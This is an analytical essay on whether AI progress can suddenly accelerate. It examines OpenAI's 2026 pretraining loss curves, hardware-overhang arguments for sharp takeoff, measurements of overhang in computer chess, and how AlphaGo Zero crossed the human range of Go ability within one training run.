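*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, in February 2026. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar loss, although Epoch AI scores them at 137.6 and 158.7.

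Raschka (2026) takes the figures as confirmation of the paper's title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. That is fair for 2026, but OpenAI's pretraining had plateaued by late 2025.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and a little under one year at the later rate.

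The factor of seven depends on the method. Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on the fit. The baseline also averages a quick fall in loss with a long plateau. Loss dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates a year apart, so the 2026 pace is only about twice the pace of that year. If GPT-3.5 is instead dated by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the earlier drop was faster than the 2026 one.

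### Why a slowdown was the default expectation

The 2026 drop in loss is still surprising given scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes the same percentage of the remaining loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, three tenfold increases would lower a loss of 0.99 by 0.108, 0.096 and then 0.086, to 0.70. The Chinchilla formula includes a floor on the loss, which makes the reductions smaller still. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year, its loss should fall more slowly each year.

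The same exponent gives a rough estimate of how much compute the 2026 fall would have required. Starting from 0.91, a reduction of 0.022 in one year takes about 1.6 times the compute, and a reduction of 0.156 takes about 43 times. Neither number is exact, because Kaplan's team fitted the exponent to web text and an old training recipe. But training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, so ordinary growth in spending cannot explain the 2026 rate.

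### Three explanations for the faster fall

The most ordinary explanation is a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the bend in METR's fit. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which gw considers enough time for another of OpenAI's largest training runs. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but does not claim to have proved it.

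The arithmetic supports gw fairly well. Two years of unused growth in compute, at three- to fourfold a year, would leave OpenAI with 9 to 16 times as much for its next serious attempt. With the 2020 exponent, that alone would reduce a loss of 0.91 to between 0.82 and 0.79. The remaining drop to 0.76 would have to come from two years of improvements in methods and data, and it seems small enough for that to be plausible.

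A more worrying explanation is that AI has started to speed up AI research. The best evidence for this concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks AI probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot judge for themselves.

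nostalgebraist (2024) raised a good objection to this reading of Anthropic's record in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, pointing out in late 2026 that the ECI break of 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models kept to their old slope until late 2025, when the slope roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the effect of reasoning training arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Coding agents were still poor in 2024, and nobody credited them with OpenAI's speed-up.

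This objection does not apply to OpenAI's loss figures, since reinforcement learning hardly affects loss. The main reason for doubt there is Pachocki's own forecast that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he does not think one has already happened.

Loss may also have fallen less abruptly than it appears. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, is concerned that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but does not rule it out, partly because OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

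OpenAI switched tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each token is harder to guess, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, a file with a total loss of 910 has an average loss of 0.91 per token when cut into 1,000 tokens and 0.96 when cut into 950. The switch could therefore have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the later fall in loss look more sudden. It could not have caused that fall unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

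Training data is a bigger problem. A model trained on more or better code will predict its company's code better without necessarily improving as much elsewhere. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. They compared the results by test scores rather than loss because the training data differed, and found that better data had raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the same holds inside OpenAI, much of the 2026 fall in loss could come from training data that happens to resemble the company's test sample. The fall would then reflect real progress at programming but be a poor guide to progress in other areas.

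Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, helps to choose between the explanations. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different datasets, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

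A fault in OpenAI's sample could not explain the bend in Anthropic's curve. If AI-assisted research were the main cause, it would be odd for the effect to be so much sharper at OpenAI, whose pretraining had stalled. A backlog at OpenAI fits the pattern best, though AI-assisted research may have contributed something at both companies.

### Why the capability indices did not break

Capability scores did not start rising faster in 2026, although one would expect them to if OpenAI's base models improved so much faster that year. Between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best ECI score rose at about 15 points a year, almost exactly the rate since 2024. METR's own index has no break at that time either.

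In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggested why the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models could climb in 2024 and 2025 while loss hardly moved. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token, but benchmark scores also depend on how well it uses a long series of tokens to work something out. The researchers' hypothesis is that the share of OpenAI's gains that came from each skill changed over time. METR labels such notes as unfinished research.

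If this is right, the steady line since 2024 is the sum of two uneven sources of progress, and it stayed straight partly because of when pretraining picked up again. Nothing in the index guarantees that it will stay straight. Alternatively, the benchmarks may have missed what improved most. OpenAI links a loss of about 0.76 to its first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the indices contain little that resembles original research.

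### What people outside the laboratories saw

Outsiders had a few hints before the 2024 break. Press reports that July described an OpenAI reasoning project code-named Strawberry but included no measurements. Anyone could try the new kind of model once o1-preview went on sale in September. It took much longer to establish that the slope had changed. METR suspected a speed-up in its first time-horizon report, in 2025, but had data on only six recent models. It confirmed the change in early 2026. Epoch AI published its comparison of curves that April, 19 months after o1-preview's release.

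OpenAI could follow the 2026 break as each training run finished. Outsiders knew that its pretraining had stalled and had heard Brockman's description of Spud, so they had reason to expect some catching up. They could not have estimated how much, because OpenAI published the figures nine months after the break. The lack of data had been the obstacle, since Cotra and Denain published their analysis only two days after the figures came out.

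The loss curve also doesn't show what the next models will be able to do. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI now expects transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but cannot tell people exactly what to prepare for. Loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to that range at the 2026 rate, and about three years at the previous rate.

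A larger paradigm change would probably be less smooth than either break. Reinforcement learning started from pretrained models that already had customers, and its gains added to theirs. Even so, it produced a jump worth more than a year of progress and roughly doubled the rate of progress, while the most trusted measure hardly changed. Progress then stayed steady in 2026 because better pretraining and better reasoning improve the same system. An emulated brain would not inherit a language model's abilities, and nobody would have a record of earlier emulations to help them tell a normal year from a break.

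## Hardware overhang, and what computer chess shows about it

If a backlog explains why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026, the company already had the chips and the ideas and only needed to combine them. A new paradigm could produce the same effect on a much larger scale. A hardware overhang is existing computing power that a new algorithm can use as soon as it arrives. With a large enough overhang, AI could gain decades' worth of hardware growth in the time it takes to copy a program onto more machines.

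### The argument that a late takeoff would be sharper

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, began with an older argument for human-level AI before 2060. Its supporters expected cheap computers to match the human brain within a few decades, and programmers to work out the software within two decades after that. Critics mostly attacked the second step, because a fast computer doesn't tell anyone how to program it. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen to takeoff if the critics were right. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their conference talk, gives the reasoning:

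1. An AI's effective intelligence is proportional to its hardware. More hardware can make it faster, make it think better or run more copies of it.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will arrive when somebody can barely afford to run it. It will occupy one of the largest computers of the day, with little left over for extra copies, and its growth will depend on the supply of new hardware.
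3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving after it is good enough. Whoever finally finds the algorithm can run many copies at once, or a few very fast ones.
4. An early takeoff should therefore be fairly gradual, and a late one sharp.

"Early" and "late" are relative to the date when hardware first becomes powerful enough for human-level AI. Someone who thinks human-level AI is far off because the software is hard should therefore expect a sharper takeoff. Sandberg thought it difficult to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

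As evidence for a software bottleneck, Sandberg noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of computer scientists 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Some research has to happen in order, because one experiment must finish before researchers can design the next. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

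Outsiders would get little warning, because they would see a long run of disappointing results before the discovery. Few governments would pay for protection against something that looked unlikely. Sandberg considered slowing hardware growth or speeding up brain emulation instead, though emulation could have its own overhang.

The third step tacitly assumes that the missing software arrives more or less all at once. If it arrives in a hundred pieces over twenty years, developers will use each piece on the hardware available at the time, and the finished algorithm may never have a large stock of idle machines to run on.

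### The size of an overhang

Suppose a project can just afford to run one copy of a human-level AI, but nobody knows the algorithm yet. If hardware per dollar doubles every d years and the discovery comes t years later, the same budget will run this many copies:

copies = 2^(t / d)

| Delay before the discovery | Hardware doubles every 2 years | Hardware doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 | 3 |
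| 10 years | 32 | 10 |
| 20 years | 1,024 | 102 |
| 30 years | 32,768 | 1,024 |

With a twenty-year overhang, a project on that budget would have a thousand copies on the first day, a number it would take twenty years to reach with no overhang.

The project could also use the hardware to run the AI faster. Salamon (2011) points out that software, unlike a brain, can run faster on a faster machine. At 1,024 times human speed, an AI would do a year's work in less than nine hours. Extra copies help less when work must happen in sequence, since a thousand copies can't start the second experiment before the first one ends. But not every program can run faster on more chips.

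### Running a system and training it

The post *taboo compute overhang* reports that "overhang" has no agreed definition and suggests avoiding the phrase. A running overhang exists when there is enough hardware to run many copies of a finished system. A training overhang exists when developers could quickly make their training runs much larger, which is close to the definition in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. A training overhang, such as OpenAI's supposed backlog, yields a better system rather than more copies of the same one.

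Training a system can itself create an overhang of hardware for running it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* distinguishes the compute needed to search for a design, to train it and to run it, and notes that people usually expect each amount to be much smaller than the one before. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimates that the hardware used to train a human-level language model could run a million or more copies of it.

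A rough calculation gives a somewhat smaller number. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and writing with it takes about two per parameter for each token. The number of parameters cancels out, so the compute used to train a model on D tokens is enough for it to write 3D tokens. For Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, that is 4.2 trillion. If training took 100 days and each copy writes ten tokens a second, the same chips could run about 49,000 copies. If the model were trained on ten times as much text in the same time, they could run ten times as many.

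The real numbers would be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. Reasoning models also generate many more tokens for each task. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a shift in compute from pretraining models to running them. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to do a job well, those 49,000 copies do only as much work as 490 would have done before.

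### Objections to the argument

A new algorithm's first version is usually inefficient. If it needs 1,000 times as much compute as a well-engineered version would, that cancels out a twenty-year overhang, and the project can run only one copy. But engineers will then have a strong incentive to improve it. If they halve the compute requirement every six months, the project will be able to run about a thousand copies after five years. If this objection is right, takeoff would be fast rather than sudden, and people would have a few years in which they could see the system working.

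Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, points out that faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. A thousandfold surplus of compute should therefore make the missing algorithm easier to find and a very long delay less likely. Sandberg would presumably answer that more experiments help little if the missing piece is a rare insight.

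After the discovery, copies doing AI research would need chips to run on, and so would their experiments. One model in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* implies that if compute stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold. Giving researchers and compute equal weight produces nearly the same limit. With that weighting, a thousand times as many researchers speed up progress about tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

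Another objection, which also applies to Bostrom's argument about hardware, is that companies will have bought up the spare hardware long before AI reaches human level. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a version of this argument as a reason to develop AI quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the chips used to train an AI can run copies of it once training ends, and that an AI using much of the world's compute might discover far more efficient algorithms. It also notes that Altman went on to build much more computing capacity.

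Heavy spending uses up the overhang for the paradigm that companies are spending on, but enlarges it for any other algorithm that can use the same chips. If somebody found a better way to build AI, data centres full of chips for language models would be available that day.

Other technologies provide little evidence about overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examines whether progress catches up after an outside event interrupts it. It found only one fairly close case in several hundred graphs, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and resumed in earnest in 1963, when record-setters began using jet engines that the aircraft industry had developed in the meantime. Even then, the record didn't quite return to its old trend.

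Optical cables are closer to what Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. Engineers needed three changes to work together before they could build the fourth generation, so progress paused. It then quickly caught up with its earlier trend but did not leap far beyond it. AI Impacts sets this case aside because the cause was technical rather than political, but that makes it more relevant to a comparison of paradigms.

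### Whether spare hardware can cause a jump by itself

In an online discussion in 2019, one participant argued that an overhang has no threshold. For any AI that becomes powerful by using spare hardware, a slightly worse AI should come a little earlier, use the same hardware and reach a slightly lower level. The other participant replied that the earlier AI must either come before the key insight and be unable to use the hardware well, or come after it and already have a sudden advantage over everything that went before.

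AI Impacts makes a similar case against jumps, using the example of an audio player. A new player can spread to millions of computers at almost no cost, but each copy replaces one that was only slightly worse. Suppose a company can run 1,000 copies of a program, and each copy of a new version does 100 tasks an hour instead of 90. Total output rises from 90,000 tasks an hour to 100,000. If the old version could not do the work at all, output rises from zero to 100,000 on the same machines.

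Each participant was right about a different kind of discovery. Spare hardware multiplies the new algorithm's improvement over the old one, so the size of the jump depends on how good the old algorithm was.

### Tree search and Elo ratings

Chess is a good test because programmers have measured their engines for decades, and modern engines can still run at the speed of old computers. A traditional chess engine uses tree search, which means it tries each legal move, then each reply, and so on. It can seldom search to the end of the game, so it stops after several levels and applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by such things as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the kings. Then it works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose its best move. A move that wins a pawn but allows a reply that costs a knight therefore scores lower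 than a quiet move that allows no such reply.

A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one level deeper could take 35 times as much work. But an engine can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply good enough to rule that move out. If it looks at the best moves first, this cuts the factor to about the square root of 35, or roughly six. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a similar estimate by Levy and Newborn, that a sixfold increase in speed lets an engine search one level deeper.

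The Elo rating turns game results into a scale of playing strength. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 50 points gives an expected score of 57 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent. In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his machine Belle against each other and found that one more level was worth about 200 points in the range from 1,400 to 2,000. A level costs about 2.6 doublings of speed, so each doubling added roughly 77 points. Above 2,000, the gains shrank.

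### The long rise to Deep Blue

Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts a beginner's rating at about 800, an average player's at 1,500 and a professional's at 2,200. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,850 in 1997. The best programs had reached about 2,000 in 1980, and Grace found that programs improved by around 50 points a year over four decades. At that pace, they would take 17 years to gain the 850 points needed to match Kasparov's rating. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997.

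The exact match is partly luck. In 1994 L. Stephen Coles calculated that programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960, which puts the date at 2001. But a four-year error over two decades is small, and anyone who followed computer chess had good reason to expect a machine to beat the champion around the turn of the century. People had also been buying and playing against weaker programs for years. At 50 points a year, programs take 13 years to improve from professional level to Kasparov's.

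Deep Blue fits the hardware-limited case in Shulman and Sandberg's argument quite well. It combined 30 processors with 480 chips IBM designed for chess, and its algorithms were simple by later standards. IBM reached the champion's level first because it could pay for a supercomputer. Programs on home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006.

The home-computer record is also smooth. The rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose from 1,631 in 1984 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 54 points a year. (AlphaZero, which learned chess by self-play, was just below 3,500 in 2017.) AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump in this record between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of normal progress.

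The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress, and new hardware caused part of it. The Swedish association moved some programs to faster machines at about the time that a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list. The average program gained 120 points, more than two years of normal progress. Grace also found large jumps in two other rating lists that had not changed their machines, so Deep Rybka 3 was an advance as well.

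### How much came from hardware and how much from software

Grace studied six areas of computing, including games, factoring large numbers and physics simulation, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain. In chess the split was about half and half, though the estimates were very noisy. Levy and Newborn had tried to explain the whole rise in playing strength from 1978 to 1989 by deeper search on faster machines, which would mean that better software contributed nothing. Grace thought this implausible, partly because the best engine of 2013 was 256 points stronger than the best of 2006 on equal hardware.

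Grace also warned that areas with good benchmarks may improve faster than others, because developers work to raise their benchmark scores. Later surveys still reached similar results. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that, across many computing problems, better algorithms often achieve the same effect as doubling the available compute every one to two years, although some fields stagnate.

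Any field with progress like this has an overhang in hindsight. If better algorithms halve the compute a task needs every year and a half, then after ten years the task needs about a hundredth of the original amount. The machines of ten years earlier could have done about a hundred times as much of the task with the later algorithms.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment to measure how much of the software progress in chess would have helped on old machines. Programmers write engines for the computers they have, so a new engine may beat an old one on a modern machine partly because its design suits modern speeds. That part of the progress would have helped less on a 1997 computer, and counting it would exaggerate the overhang.

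Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tried one direction of the comparison, running old engines on new hardware. Hippke first chose Fritz, a strong program from 1997, but its versions from that time do not work with modern testing software. A substitute, Rebel 6.0, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern version of the free engine Stockfish, so the results could not show how much weaker it was. Hippke therefore compared the Stockfish versions of 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, while good home processors had become only eight times as fast. Depending on the rating list, faster hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the gain and better algorithms the rest. Hippke tested only fast games, so the split could be different at tournament speed.

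### Modern engines on old machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine, until it played at Kasparov's level. It then needed no more computing power than a 100 MHz home computer from 1994 could supply, so beating Kasparov with 2016 algorithms would not have required a supercomputer. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

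A more careful test followed in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021). Hippke repeatedly halved the engine's thinking time and played each version against the one before. These are some of the results:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

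Hippke now estimated that home computers could have reached Kasparov's level in 1997. Chess programs on home computers actually reached it around 2006, so the overhang was about nine years.

The measurements are also consistent with an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second. At the test's average of 22.5 seconds per move, it could search about 140,000 positions per move, which gives a rating near 2,980, well above Kasparov's. The overhang in chess was therefore somewhere between nine and twelve years. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because ratings from games between engines don't translate exactly into human ratings.

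In the table, going from 17,000 positions to 17.5 million takes about 1,000 times as much compute, the same factor as a twenty-year overhang in the earlier example. This raises the engine's rating by 863 points, from the level of a strong human player to far beyond Kasparov, but the last 16-fold increase adds only 97 of those points. Another engine, Houdini 3, levelled off later, so part of this flattening is specific to Stockfish 8. Even so, Sandberg's first premise, that effective intelligence is proportional to hardware, is too simple. An overhang matters much more to a system that is still improving steeply with compute than to one that has levelled off. Running a thousand copies of a weak engine would not have helped against Kasparov, because each copy would play as weakly as the original.

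Neural-network chess engines do worse on old machines. Hippke found that the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a late-1990s processor, and that larger networks may not run on such a machine at all. If a future AI algorithm needs a kind of chip that hardly exists yet, older computers won't add to its overhang, and there will be little overhang until factories have made enough of the new chips.

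### Why the chess overhang produced no sudden jump

If somebody had released Stockfish 8 in 1995, home computers would have surpassed the world champion overnight, without new chips or any earlier sign in the rating lists. Rebel 6.0, a leading commercial engine of the 1990s, had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 would have had a rating of about 2,980 on a slightly slower machine. That 565-point difference equals 11 years of normal progress and would have given Stockfish an expected score of 96 percent against Rebel.

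That did not happen, because nobody found all of Stockfish 8's algorithms at once. Programmers found better ways to store positions, better evaluation formulas and better rules for skipping moves. Each new engine replaced a slightly worse predecessor, of the kind described in the 2019 discussion. The machines could always have played much better than they did, but no single discovery closed much of the gap.

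Developers also needed fast computers to find these improvements. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of short games. By Hippke's measurements, a good processor from 2021 searches about 11,500 times as many positions per second as the 1995 Pentium, which would have needed eight days to repeat a one-minute game. Programmers in 1995 could have used shallower searches, but they could not have tuned an engine in the same way. Hardware that could run Stockfish 8 existed about a decade before anyone had a comparable engine, but it was too slow for the testing needed to develop one.

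Programmers also shared what they learned. Robert Houdart, who wrote the top engine of 2013, said he had taken many techniques from free engines such as Stockfish, whereas twenty years earlier a programmer had to invent everything from scratch. Sharing made it harder for one team to build a large secret lead. Grace found no sign that it had sped up progress overall.

Progress in computer chess may have been unusually gradual. Christiano chose chess for its long history and consistent measurements, but a commenter on the post objected that these are signs of a problem that never had a breakthrough. The commenter wrote that in other problems, a single paper has reduced the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. If hardware doubles every two years, hardware growth alone would take about 133 years to match that. If a discovery like that produced human-level AI, no slightly weaker version would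 come first and use up the overhang.

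## Go programs and other agents trained by self-play

Go is the usual counterexample to the gradual progress of computer chess. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position, so the methods behind Deep Blue worked badly. Grace (2020) found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero covered the same range in about a day and a half by playing against itself. If programs like this, rather than language models, had led AI, they might have passed through the whole range of human ability in a single training run.

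### How the programs learn

DeepMind built three generations of these programs, all of which combine neural networks with a tree search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the original AlphaGo, which had two networks. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising moves. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position, as a chess engine's evaluation function does. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict the winners of games the program played against itself.

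AlphaGo Zero uses no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it learns:

1. A single network, which starts with random settings, looks at a position and gives both the move probabilities and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows moves that the network likes, that have led to good positions so far or that the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there.
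3. The program usually plays the move that the simulations visited most often.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's visit counts, and its estimate closer to the actual result.
6. If the new network wins more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over and generates the next games.

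In step 5, training reduces this quantity for each position:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the probability from the search. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but 960 of the 1,600 simulations choose it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60 percent. The next search starts from this better guess, so it can look further ahead and find even better moves.

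AlphaZero applies the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind removed the parts of the program that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. It also dropped the 55 percent test and kept updating one network. Although the algorithm is general, DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so each network plays only one.

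### Ratings and training times

DeepMind rated its Go programs on a single Elo scale. The last column lists the chips each program used while playing. TPUs are Google's AI chips.

| Version | Best-known result | Elo rating | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
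| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |

In the ten months between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, the program's rating rose by 1,119 points while the number of chips it used fell by a factor of twelve. Much of the gain came from better network design. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on the same set of games, a newer kind of layer added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about another 600.

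AlphaZero's training times, from DeepMind's article *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), are the best-known numbers in this field:

| Game | Program to beat | Time to pass it | Full training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 13 days |

(The 2017 preprint gave 8 hours for Go. AlphaGo Lee was also no longer the best Go program by then.)

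These times are short partly because DeepMind used so many chips. According to the preprint, 5,000 TPUs generated the games. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

The same algorithm also produced very different jumps in different games. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839, which is a score of 57 percent and a lead of about 52 Elo points. That is roughly a year of normal progress in computer chess, although frequent draws make the gap look smaller. AlphaZero reached this level in an afternoon, but chess programmers had already spent decades bringing their programs close to it.

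The real jump may have been in generality, since one algorithm had mastered three games. AI Impacts considers this possibility but points out that a jump in a measure is less informative if few people had been trying to improve it before.

### Whether AlphaGo was a surprise

AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui surprised experts. According to the 2016 paper, people had expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a professional on the full-sized board. DeepMind kept the match quiet for three months and announced it on 27 January 2016. One expert quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) then thought it quite likely that superhuman play was within reach. The match against Lee Sedol began six weeks after the announcement. Between October and March, AlphaGo had gained 595 rating points, enough for the March version to score about 97 percent against the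 October one. Anybody who judged it by the published games therefore underestimated it.

Extrapolating the long-run trend gave a less pessimistic forecast than the experts did. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* collects public games between people and leading programs. One amateur grade in Go is worth about one extra stone given to the weaker player at the start. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, was at about 6 kyu, a middling amateur grade. By 2011 the program Zen had reached about amateur 5 dan, ten grades higher. A top professional is about four grades above that on the site's scale, so at the same pace programs would have reached that level in about 2017.

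This is a line through two points, and the ratings come from different systems. Progress was also very uneven. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which let the programs use more computing power, and late in 2014 they began trying deep neural networks. A forecaster in 2011 could have got the date right only by assuming that another idea as good as Monte Carlo search would arrive in time.

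AlphaGo was a clear jump over rival programs. It won 99.8 percent of its games against them, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 1,100 Elo points. A chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) shows a similar gap, with the earlier program Crazy Stone at about 1,900 and AlphaGo Fan at about 3,100.

Some of that lead came from hardware. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. But hardware cannot explain most of it, because AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs even without search. DeepMind also had far more money and staff than the small teams that wrote most Go programs. In Bostrom's terms, effort rose sharply just as a new idea reduced recalcitrance. Outsiders could have noticed both the effort and the idea, since Google had bought DeepMind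 in 2014 and papers on neural networks for Go were public, but they could not have known how well the two would work together.

### The human range inside one training run

Three hours into its first training run, which lasted three days, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory and influence. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten one of the best players in the world, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. It went from beginner level to surpassing AlphaGo Lee in about 33 hours. AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee in less than a tenth of its 13-day Go run.

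AlphaGo Zero's rating did not level off at human level. Ke Jie, the world's best player in 2017, was rated about 3,700, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated almost 1,500 points higher, though ratings of people and programs are only roughly comparable.

A research field progresses much more slowly than a program improves during a single training run. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that programs for that strategy game took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. People outside a laboratory see only finished programs. If the decisive improvement happens within a run, the developers may have a day or two of warning, and everybody else may have none.

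Even the developers might misjudge how capable an agent is. AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them in their first few lessons. A tester who used ladders to check for basic competence would have mistaken a strong player for a novice.

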